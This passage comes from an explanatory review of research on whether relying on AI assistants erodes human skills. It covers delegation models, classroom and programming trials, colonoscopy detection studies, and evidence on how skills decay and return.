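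Some direct evidence suggests that delegation grows with use. In one study, programmers accepted 30% of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, at first and 34% six months later. Less experienced programmers accepted more. But the programmers may just have learned to get better suggestions, and acceptance rates don't measure whether their own skills had declined.

### Do people learn while delegating?

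In the basic version of Huang and Vishnoi's model, the translator learns nothing from the texts she delegates. That is clearly too strict if she reads the chatbot's drafts closely and asks about its choices. A variant adds learning from AI, with strength β. If she delegates everything, her skill then settles at

βθₐ / (β + Δ)

instead of at zero. With Δ = 2 and an AI skill of 0.8, a β of 2 leaves her at 0.4 and a β of 8 at 0.64. She never quite reaches the AI's level, but the "low-skill" outcome might be perfectly adequate. The size of β compared with Δ therefore matters a great deal, and it probably depends on how people use AI. Park and colleagues cite a school trial in which students who got hints instead of answers showed no loss of skill afterwards.

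The variant also has the odd consequence that anyone better than the AI declines towards the AI's level. It implies that an expert translator would get worse by reading mediocre translations, when she might equally improve by correcting them.

In another variant, the quality of the AI's output depends on the user's skill, because a good translator writes better instructions and catches more mistakes. As the user's skill falls, the AI's results also get worse, which weakens the reason to delegate. If the output depended entirely on the user's skill, the loop would disappear.

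### Do people notice the loss?

Huang and Vishnoi assume that people can compare their own work accurately with the AI's. The accountants couldn't make that comparison because they had stopped doing the work. When the director asked one of them where some figures in a tax report came from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, overestimating the AI's skill enlarges the region that leads to low skill, and underestimating it shrinks that region. By the same reasoning, people who overestimate their own skill would delegate less and get more practice. Someone who doesn't notice that she is getting worse therefore has less reason to delegate more, which weakens the loop. But she also has no reason to start practising again, and she may discover the loss only when the AI is unavailable. The accountants seem closer to this description than to the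 model's well-informed user.

### Interventions the models suggest

The most consistent recommendation is to learn a skill before using AI for it. When κ is 3, the translator who starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her work to an AI with a skill of 0.5 ends up on the low side. If she practises alone until her skill reaches 0.5 before delegating 30%, she ends up on the high side. Krakauer likewise recommends that schools teach arithmetic before calculators and programming before coding assistants.

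Compulsory practice also helps, though small amounts may not be enough. In Park and colleagues' simulations with an AI capability of 0.9, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their average skill by 92%, but only from 0.16 to 0.31. Requiring 40% raised it to 0.53. Under Huang and Vishnoi's formula for fixed delegation, with Δ = 2, someone who delegates 80% of her work settles at a skill of only 0.11. Occasional AI failures had a similar benefit in Park and colleagues' simulations, because they forced people to do the work themselves.

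Huang and Vishnoi tested three ways of changing how people decide to delegate.

One intervention adds a penalty for using AI, perhaps through extra steps or a course that gives credit for unaided work. If the AI's skill is 0.8, its average error is 0.04. A penalty of 0.21 would raise that to 0.25 in the user's mind, as if the AI's skill were 0.5. The balance point would then be at a delegation level of 0.33 instead of 0.11. However, the user would give up some of the AI's immediate benefit and might resent this.

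Another approach penalises AI-written work when a teacher detects it. In the model, the penalty raises the error of detected work from (1 − θₐ)² to 1 − θₐ, where θₐ is the AI's skill. The higher error is still small for very good AI. Even with perfect detection, an AI with a skill of 0.8 would seem as good as an unpenalised AI with a skill of about 0.55, and real detection is far from perfect.

The remaining method encourages people to reduce their use of the AI faster whenever their own work is better than the AI's. It enlarges the safe region, but the equations imply that it makes no difference to anyone whose skill starts below the AI's. Beginners, who are most at risk, would not see their own work outperform the AI's, so the method would not prompt them to cut back.

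Rinta-Kahila and colleagues draw practical advice from the accounting firm's case. Because skill is hard to measure, they advise managers to check whether staff still know the steps of a task, whether they keep up with the rules and whether they examine the results. The firm's old program had an explanation feature, but almost nobody used it, so such a feature wouldn't have been enough by itself. After the episode, the firm told team leaders to stop supplying the answers and to help only when the team was stuck.

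### Results that would count against the models

Huang and Vishnoi list findings that would count against their model. One would be that a user's position relative to the estimated boundary doesn't predict later unassisted performance. Another would be that early reliance has no effect on later skill among people who started out equally skilled. A third would be that better AI doesn't lower the level of delegation at which people start to lose skill.

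The first two tests could show at most that delegation affects skill. To find out whether skill also affects delegation, researchers could train a random half of a group of users and then check whether they delegate less to the AI than the untrained half.

Krakauer proposes a more demanding experiment, in which researchers gradually make a tool more available and then less available to the same people. If disuse alone explains the loss of skill, skill should depend on how much people currently practise, and it should return as availability falls. If there are two stable outcomes, skill should stay low until availability is far below the level at which people lost the skill. Krakauer also suggests teaching two groups the same material with the same tool, introducing the tool before the skill in one group and after it in the other. If both groups eventually performed equally well without the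 tool, the order of learning would matter much less than the model predicts.

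## What happens when AI help is withdrawn after short use

The models in the previous section assume that people learn less from tasks they hand to AI. Researchers can test this in an afternoon. Suppose a teacher randomly assigns half a class to practise fractions with a chatbot and the other half to practise without one, then gives everyone the same test to take alone. If the two groups' scores differ by more than chance would explain, the way they practised must be the reason.

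The final test is necessary because practice scores show little about learning. A pupil who copies twelve right answers gets full marks for practice but may have learned nothing. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, draws on an older finding that learning often lasts longer when practice feels harder. People learn partly by searching their memory and correcting their own mistakes, so they may learn less when an assistant does that work for them.

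An experiment like this can detect less learning or less effort, but it can't show that people lose a skill they have had for years, because an hour is too short for such a skill to fade. The group that used AI can also score lower without getting worse, if the group without AI improved more. To find out whether doctors and other experienced workers lose skills, researchers have to follow them for much longer.

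### Fractions with an assistant that knew the answers

In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments on withdrawing AI help after short use, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, 354 people worked through 12 fraction problems, which started with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 and got harder. About half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it every problem and solution, so anyone who typed "answer?" got the right answer at once. The researchers then removed the assistant, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their score.

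People who had practised with GPT-5 solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 74% for the control group. However, the two groups were no longer comparable. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, reasoning that they probably couldn't do fractions, but people in the AI group could solve three by copying GPT-5's answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group.

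The second experiment fixed this by basing exclusions on three easy problems that people attempted before the AI appeared. Both groups then lost about 12% of their members. The control group also had a sidebar, which disappeared when the assistant did. It showed worked examples that everyone had already seen. The gap in test scores shrank to 6 points. The third experiment used reading comprehension questions modeled on the SAT, an American college admissions test.

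| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, control | Skipped after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The second experiment gives the best estimate because it was the largest and made the fairest comparison. Each person had three test problems, so a gap of 6 points means about one fewer correct answer for every five or six people. The difference in skipped problems could easily be due to chance.

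In both fraction experiments, one of the three test problems had also appeared during practice. People who had worked it out a few minutes earlier had an advantage over people who had copied the answer, but they may have learned only how to do that problem. The reading experiment had no such overlap and still showed a gap, although its single-question pretest was a weaker check that the groups started out equal.

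### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the assistant mainly to get answers. They solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. The remaining 12%, who said they hadn't used the assistant at all, solved 89%.

These differences suggest that asking for answers caused the harm, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who ignored it practised without help, just as the control group did, yet scored 12 points higher. The most likely explanation is that people who turn down answers tend to be better at fractions or more motivated to do them. By the same reasoning, those who asked for answers were probably a little weaker or less motivated to begin with, and would have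 scored somewhat lower even without AI. The groups did about equally well on the pretest, but it had only three easy problems, which can't measure ability or motivation well.

A stronger test assigns the kind of help at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), later published in *PNAS*, reports such a test with nearly 1,000 high school pupils in Turkey. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education*, one group practised maths with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and guided pupils with hints, and a third had only traditional resources such as the textbook. The sessions covered about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades, according to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

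Pupils using GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice than the textbook group, and those using GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that on an exam without AI, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same. A school that tracked only homework marks would therefore have seen large gains with both chatbots and missed the lack of improvement on the exam.

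Bastani and colleagues randomised the type of chatbot, so their results are better evidence that its design matters than the comparison between answer-seekers and hint-seekers in Liu and colleagues' study. But GPT Tutor had both hints and teachers' input, so it isn't clear which prevented the loss. Fan also notes that failing to detect a deficit suggests the safeguards worked but doesn't establish it.

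### Learning a new programming tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied a skill their participants didn't yet have, unlike the adults in the fraction experiments, who had learned fractions at school. They asked 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once, to complete two short tasks with it. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

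The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the programmers without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group wasn't significantly faster on average, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all 26 people in the AI group completed both tasks within the 35-minute limit, compared with 22 of the 26 without AI.

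Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six styles.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time (minutes) | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
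| Asked questions at first, then had it write the rest | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

People who asked for explanations scored about as well as the programmers without AI. The two who scored 86% are too few to show that their method is better. People who repeatedly had the assistant fix errors had the lowest scores and took the longest, so this approach doesn't seem to have helped even with getting the work done. But these groups are tiny, and people chose their own style. They may have asked only about concepts because they could already write the code, or kept asking for fixes because they were struggling with the task.

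The conditions also encouraged copying, because participants were paid a flat $150 and told to work as fast as they could. Some jobs are like that, but most people wouldn't set out to learn a library that way.

In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people told not to use AI used it anyway, and stricter warnings reduced this only to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin then switched to a different recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings. Liu and colleagues also recruited online and asked people not to use outside help, so some of their control group may have cheated too. If they did so during practice, the true effect of AI could be larger than reported.

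### Trials that found a gain

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite under close supervision. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI and had a ChatGPT account open. Everyone then took a short test without AI, with a chance of prize money for correct answers.

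Students without access to AI averaged 56.3%, and those with access scored 6.7 points higher. A week later, on a test they hadn't been told about, the students who'd had access were still 5.1 points ahead. These figures include the roughly one-third of students with access to AI who didn't use it.

Some of the first gain may have come from cheating. Students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this could account for up to about a third of the gain. Cheating is less likely to explain the result a week later, because that test used different questions.

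A likely reason the results differ from those of the maths and programming trials is that the AI took over different work. In the fraction experiments, it could do the calculations that the test required, whereas at Middlebury it could write the essay but the test covered the subject. Both Middlebury groups studied for about the same time, but students with AI spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching for information, which may have given them more time to understand gene editing. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AI group's essays were also somewhat clearer and more relevant a week later, when the students wrote without help.

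Other trials have also found gains. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam, with prizes for doing well. Some had only textbook material, and others also had a tutor based on GPT-4. Contractor and Reyes report that the tutor raised exam scores by 0.34 standard deviations, and they put the average gain across 13 earlier randomised experiments at 0.18 standard deviations. That average is probably somewhat too favourable because it leaves out Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and the Brazilian trial described below, all of which found losses.

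A chatbot can therefore make a lesson more or less effective, and the average effect across a set of experiments depends heavily on which lessons researchers chose to study.

### Did people know less, or try less?

A low score on an unassisted test could mean that people hadn't learned the material, that losing the assistant had unsettled them, or that they weren't motivated to continue without it.

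Surprise may have affected the results of Liu and colleagues' experiments. Participants knew that they would have to solve some problems without AI, but not when. The control group also lost a sidebar of tips, which made the interruption more equal, but losing tips is less disruptive than losing an AI that supplies every answer.

In *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, Barcaui (2025) randomly assigned 120 Brazilian undergraduates to study artificial intelligence with ChatGPT or by traditional methods, then gave them an unannounced test after 45 days. The ChatGPT group averaged 5.75 out of 10 and the others 6.85, according to ScienceAlert's *Study Finds ChatGPT May Help You Learn Faster, But There's a Catch*. Surprise at losing the assistant can't explain the lower score, because by then nobody was in the middle of a task or expecting to have an assistant.

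Lower effort is a more serious possibility. Liu and colleagues counted skipped problems as unsolved, and in all three experiments the gap between the groups in problems skipped was about half the gap in problems solved. If people could have solved every problem they skipped, giving up would account for roughly half the harm and wrong answers for the rest. Of the problems people attempted in the second experiment, the AI group got about 79% right and the control group about 83%. Carelessness could also explain some of those errors.

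Liu and colleagues propose that fast answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so that solving it alone feels harder than before. This would make them more likely to ask for help next time, and each request would strengthen the habit. If so, the loop between skill and delegation could begin with a loss of patience, before any skill has declined. The experiments couldn't test this because participants never got the assistant back.

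Neither group was paid for correct answers, so low stakes alone can't explain the gap, but they could make a loss of patience more visible. Someone who has just had twelve problems done for her may well skip the thirteenth if nothing depends on it, yet solve it in an exam. Researchers could test this by paying a randomly chosen half of the participants for each correct test answer and measuring how much the gap shrinks.

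In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) paid 124 adults for correct answers to logic puzzles. Each puzzle involved putting six objects in order from a set of clues. In the middle phase, some participants could press a button that revealed the correct position of one object. The researchers described this as AI assistance, although it was a simulation, not a chatbot. A solved puzzle earned one point, and each press deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in another.

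In the final phase, without the button, all the groups were equally accurate. But people who had been offered cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had never had help and 87 for those who had been offered more expensive help. The slower pace looks more like a lack of practice than giving up, because people who had stopped trying would probably have answered quickly and badly. However, the bonuses in that phase were small, at 18 cents per puzzle.

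The same experiment shows that a group can score lower than the control group without having declined. The number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose in every group between the first phase and the last. It rose by 1.95 for people without help and by 1.32 for people with easy access to help, though the evidence for this difference was weak.

Time is another part of the explanation, since people who finish in half the time get half the exposure. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) compared 55 students with and without AI. On one task, those without AI worked for 11.4 minutes on average and those with it for 5.9. Straight after the session, 85% of the students without AI could accurately recall a line of the code they had submitted, compared with 48% of those with it. Shen and Tamkin's two groups took about equally long, though, and the AI group still learned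 less.

The time AI saves may matter more outside a laboratory. Contractor and Reyes point out that their students had little else to do during the session, whereas a student at home can use AI to finish early and go out. That student would have to learn more per minute to make up for the shorter study time.

### Getting help without losing the practice

Fan distinguishes the help that researchers assign from the thinking that people actually do. People can copy from a chatbot designed to give hints, or carefully check an answer from one that gives solutions. Three of the trials Fan reviewed randomly varied the type of help, but none randomly varied how much of the thinking people did themselves. Advice about how to use a chatbot therefore has weaker support than advice about how to design one.

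The evidence is strongest for hints. In addition to the study of Bastani and colleagues' tutor, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment with 274 people in which maths help written by ChatGPT led to learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who got no help. Comparing with no help is a weaker test than comparing with a textbook. Hints can be too vague, however. Fan cites a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues with 329 students, in which the odds of students revising their work were about three times as high when they got specific directions as when they got questions that only prompted them to reflect. Beginners often didn't know what to do with the questions.

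Most of the evidence for asking AI for explanations comes from people who chose to ask for them. At Middlebury, Contractor and Reyes used a language model to classify students' chats. After a week, students who had used ChatGPT to help them think were 0.29 standard deviations ahead of the control group, and those who had it do the work were 0.19 ahead. Both estimates are so uncertain that the true effects could easily be equal. Contractor and Reyes nevertheless conclude in their October 2026 revision that the gains last for the first group and fade for the second, which matches the pattern among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

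Trying a problem alone first is a plausible remedy, but there is little direct evidence that it works. In the puzzle experiment, people improved more if they spent a larger share of their time working before they asked for help, while the number of times they asked made no difference. Wu and colleagues estimate that one extra minute of independent work out of 20 was associated with 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. However, participants chose when to ask, so more determined people might have both waited longer and learned more.

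Some randomised trials have required people to do part of the work themselves. In one that Fan cites, by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI assessed and guided them, and they improved by almost one standard deviation on most measures. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners could use AI to write code but then had to modify code by hand. They did as well as other beginners on a later test without AI, and no worse after a week. Neither trial isolates the effect of doing one's own work, but both show that people can use AI regularly in training and still perform without it.

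Raising the cost of help, a small version of the penalty Huang and Vishnoi considered in their model, may also protect learning. In the puzzle experiment, people asked for help 6.7 times on average at the lower cost and 3.3 times when the cost nearly doubled. The difference passed only a lenient statistical test, so the evidence that a lower cost leads to more use is weak. The effect on later speed was clearer, as people offered help at the higher cost ended up about as quick as those who had none. Wu and colleagues also suggest delaying help or giving only part of it, but they didn't test either.

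People can avoid all these remedies by using a chatbot that simply gives the answer. When Liu and colleagues told people they could ask for hints, answers or solutions, most asked for answers. A school can give its pupils a tutor that only offers hints, but a pupil stuck in the evening can open a different chatbot. Liu and colleagues therefore regard such tutors as a "band-aid" and want developers to train general assistants with users' long-term abilities in mind. They haven't shown that people would keep using an assistant that sometimes declined to help.

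## What studies over months and years show about lost skills

The single-session trials were too short to detect deskilling. To detect it, researchers need people who were already good at a task, a measurement of their skill before they started using AI, and another after they have used it for some time. Few studies have all three, and the best known is about colonoscopy.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a thin camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyse the video as the doctor works and mark anything suspicious on the screen. Like a chatbot, it can take over part of a task that the user used to do alone. But it doesn't converse, so studies of it have no bearing on sycophancy or attachment.

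### Detection rates in Poland

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. In late 2021, the centres installed detection software that switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. This let the researchers compare the doctors' work before the software arrived with their work on later days when it was off.

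In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The fall matters because patients of doctors who find more adenomas are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

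Doctors found nearly the same number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, before (0.062 per colonoscopy) and after (0.063). The extra misses may therefore have been mostly smaller growths, although advanced adenomas were too rare for the study to detect a moderate change.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors came to rely on the software and were less focused and motivated without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes moved less during a colonoscopy when AI was on. A doctor who is used to waiting for a mark on the screen might search less thoroughly but still recognise an adenoma when looking straight at it. That would be more a change of habit than a loss of knowledge, and it could happen much faster.

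### Other explanations for the fall

A before-and-after comparison can make AI appear responsible for the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that doctors may have found growths less often because they were busier and more tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation and a changing mix of patients to the possible causes.

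The later patients included more men, who have adenomas more often, but were also slightly younger than the earlier ones, which makes adenomas less likely. After the researchers adjusted for sex and age, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before AI was introduced. They couldn't adjust for unrecorded factors, including how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel and, for 37% of patients, why they had come.

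Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of colonoscopies, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI, though this difference could be due to chance. An earlier trial had found that the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would have brought the rate to around 34% if nothing else had changed. A heavier workload or different patients would lower detection both with and without the AI. So would a habit of searching less thoroughly, because the software can only flag what the camera shows. The data aren't enough to tell how much each of these factors contributed, if at all.

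The fall also varied widely between centres. The table gives detection rates without AI, with the later figures calculated from the study's counts.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | −3.8 |

Rates fell the most at the two centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain the differences between centres, but it is a weaker explanation for the overall fall, because the centres were not chosen for their high starting rates. However, without centre 3, the overall rate would have fallen from 24.7% to 20.2%, a drop that chance could explain.

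The journal later printed several letters about the study, including *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025). Three of the study's authors replied that their work was "hypothesis-generating" and that the field now needed rigorous trials to find out whether the effect was real.

### Later colonoscopy studies

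The closest thing to a replication so far, a Norwegian study, found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a measure that doesn't require laboratory tests.

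| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found polyps more often while they had AI. Afterwards, their odds of finding one were almost the same as before AI, once the researchers allowed for differences in which doctors did the colonoscopies. Their unadjusted rate was higher than at the start, mainly because doctors who found more polyps did a larger share of the final colonoscopies. The experienced doctors' rate barely changed in any phase.

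This is weaker evidence against deskilling than it looks. The range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it much. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that some experienced doctors may have been averse to using it. Doctors who ignored the software would have kept practising without it, so there would be no reason to expect their skills to decline.

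Both results could be right, because the two studies measured different things. When researchers measured the Polish doctors' work without AI, the doctors were still using it on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any deskilling may disappear once the AI is gone. If so, the doctors are more likely to have got into a habit of paying less attention than to have forgotten what an adenoma looks like.

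Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, also found no decline in detection without AI, even though AI remained in use. Over three years, half the examination rooms at one centre had detection software. In the rooms without it, detection kept improving among doctors who already found adenomas in at least a quarter of patients and didn't change significantly among the others.

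Doctors can improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, points out that the research team included developers of the software. The editorial also wrongly describes the Polish fall as largest among less experienced doctors, though all 19 doctors in that study were highly experienced.

There is little evidence on doctors who learn with AI from the start. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than doctors trained conventionally, but it compared only six people.

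### Chatbots over weeks and months

Long studies of chatbots are harder to find. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences, which published roughly 18,000 papers in 2025 alone, and found none about deskilling. The search missed a good deal of work by psychologists and education researchers, who mostly publish elsewhere, but it suggests that the people who build these systems have paid the subject little attention.

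The most widely reported long study is *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, which Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues released in 2025. Over four months, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither, while scalp sensors recorded the electrical activity of their brains. In a final session, 18 of them switched: those who had used ChatGPT wrote without it, and those who had written unaided used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions than people who had practised writing unaided, which the researchers linked to what they call "cognitive debt".

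The sample was very small, with eighteen people divided between two groups. The comparison was also uneven, because the former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the study, while the others had already done it three times. The difference could reflect how used they were to the task. Brain connectivity also doesn't measure writing ability. It might be weaker because someone is making less effort, and it can't show that their essays got worse. The study is weak evidence that anyone lost a skill. Krakauer rates it and similar studies as moderate support, over a short period, for the idea that people become more capable with a tool and less capable without it.

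*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) directly measured whether a chatbot that corrects people's mistakes about the news also teaches them to spot false news themselves. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 people judged whether news pictures and their headlines were real or fake. Each session had three steps.

1. Participants judged four items alone.
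2. They discussed the same four with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which tried to talk them out of wrong answers, then judged them again.
3. They judged new items alone.

The discussions raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on average. But accuracy on the new items afterwards was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first, nearly all because people mistook more fake items for real ones.

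A person who had lost the skill should also do worse at the start of a session, before talking to the chatbot. Accuracy at that stage fell by 6.8 points over the four weeks, but the uncertainty range runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7, so there may have been no real change. Rani and colleagues suggest that the larger fall after the discussions came at least partly from tiredness or a short-lived dependence on the chatbot, and that people recovered between sessions.

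The study had no comparison group that did the same task without AI, so scores may have dropped because people were bored with judging headlines by the third session. The researchers also adjusted for differences between people but apparently not between items, so scores could have dropped because a few of the fakes in the final week were more convincing. The result is good evidence that the discussions didn't improve people's ability to spot fakes, but much weaker evidence that they harmed it.

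Participants' accuracy without AI didn't improve at any stage, but some thought they were learning. Rani and colleagues classified 27% of participants as initially doubting the chatbot and then becoming more confident in it. One of them complained in the first session that it hadn't cited its sources, and four weeks later credited it with teaching them to compare several sources. People's own impressions therefore seem a poor guide to whether they have gained a skill.

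People whose chatbot asked them guiding questions tended to detect more fakes on their own afterwards, which fits the earlier evidence that hints do less harm than answers. But the link could easily be a coincidence, because the researchers checked many conversational habits and did not assign the questions at random.

### Support workers who kept their gains

A much larger study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond points the other way. It examined 5,172 customer-support workers at a firm that introduced a generative AI assistant, which suggested replies during live conversations with customers. Tsipursky (2026) reports in *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* that workers with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and that newer and less skilled workers gained the most.

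The assistant sometimes went down, which let the researchers see how people worked without it. Workers who had used it kept some of their gains during these outages. Less experienced workers had also begun to communicate more like the firm's best ones, which suggests they had learned from the assistant's suggestions.

This differs from the school trial in which unrestricted ChatGPT lowered exam scores, perhaps because people used the AI's output differently. Tsipursky suggests that a support worker gets useful practice by editing a suggested reply, sending it and reading the customer's response, whereas a pupil who copies an answer skips the exercise. The worker also finds out quickly when a suggestion was bad, while a doctor who misses an adenoma usually never finds out. No experiment has tested these explanations against each other.

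Novices benefited most clearly, so the study provides little evidence about whether experts lose skills. Novices may improve by copying good replies all day, but workers who already wrote better ones might get out of practice. The outages were also unplanned, so they may have come at unusual times, and the evidence covers only how well people managed for a short while. Still, it comes from real work and is a good reason not to assume that using AI makes people worse at their jobs.

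### Skills that go unused for longer

ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so nobody has decades of experience with a modern chatbot. Evidence about skill loss over longer periods has to come from studies of other technologies and of people who stopped practising a skill altogether.

Krakauer cites a meta-analysis that combined 189 results from 53 studies of skills people had stopped using. People lost almost no skill immediately after training, but after a year without practice their performance had fallen by about 1.4 standard deviations. A drop that large would put the average person below about 92% of people who had just finished training.

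Most chatbot users won't lose that much. The meta-analysis covers people who didn't use the skill at all, whereas a manager who has a chatbot draft her reports still reads and corrects them and occasionally writes one herself. It also measures decline from the end of training, when a skill is fresh, and someone who has written reports for twenty years would probably forget more slowly. It applies best to tasks that people hand over completely soon after learning them, such as when a graduate learns to write computer code in June and lets AI write all of it from July.

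Long experience may offer less protection against skill loss than people expect. In research on pilots that Krakauer cites, manual flying skill depended on how recently pilots had practised rather than on how much they had flown overall. A captain with thousands of hours could therefore be rusty after relying on the autopilot for a long time. Flying by hand requires quick, precise movements, which few chatbot tasks do, so the skills people use in those tasks may fade at a quite different rate. Recent practice is probably still important for keeping them.

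Satellite navigation is a closer comparison in one respect, because it gives people a finished answer to a mental problem. Krakauer considers the evidence linking it to poorer spatial memory strong and cites a study that followed people over time. By contrast, people who use a map keep what they learned from it after putting it away. A chatbot can work like either one, depending on whether people ask it for explanations or only for answers.

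People with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use satellite navigation, which may explain part of the link between its use and weak navigation skills. Some of what looks like lost skill is also skill that people never developed. A driver who follows instructions round a new city, for example, never makes a mental map of it.

### How quickly skills return

People usually relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in the 1880s by memorising lists of syllables, forgetting them and memorising them again in fewer attempts. A person who performs badly on the first day without AI may therefore need much less practice than a beginner to regain the skill, but a single test can't distinguish the two.

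The studies in this section fit that pattern, though none measured relearning properly. In the misinformation study, people seemed to recover at least partly within two weeks. The experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps at almost their original rate after AI was removed, and they may never have become worse. The accounting firm's staff took longer to recover, but they had forgotten actual rules.

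Recovery probably depends on what was lost. Someone who has stopped paying attention can start again quickly, but someone who has forgotten how depreciation works needs to be taught it again. Rani and colleagues also note that in other fields, some skills have returned after people stopped using a tool, while others have remained worse.

### Whether the loss matters

If a machine does a task well, practising it by hand takes time that could go to something more useful. Van de Sande and colleagues apply this argument to AI-assisted colonoscopy, describing the change in doctors' skills as "skill reallocation", in which doctors who no longer have to watch every frame so closely can concentrate on exposing the whole bowel lining and deciding what to do about the growths they find. They think this change becomes dangerous only if hospitals don't preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is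 absent or wrong.

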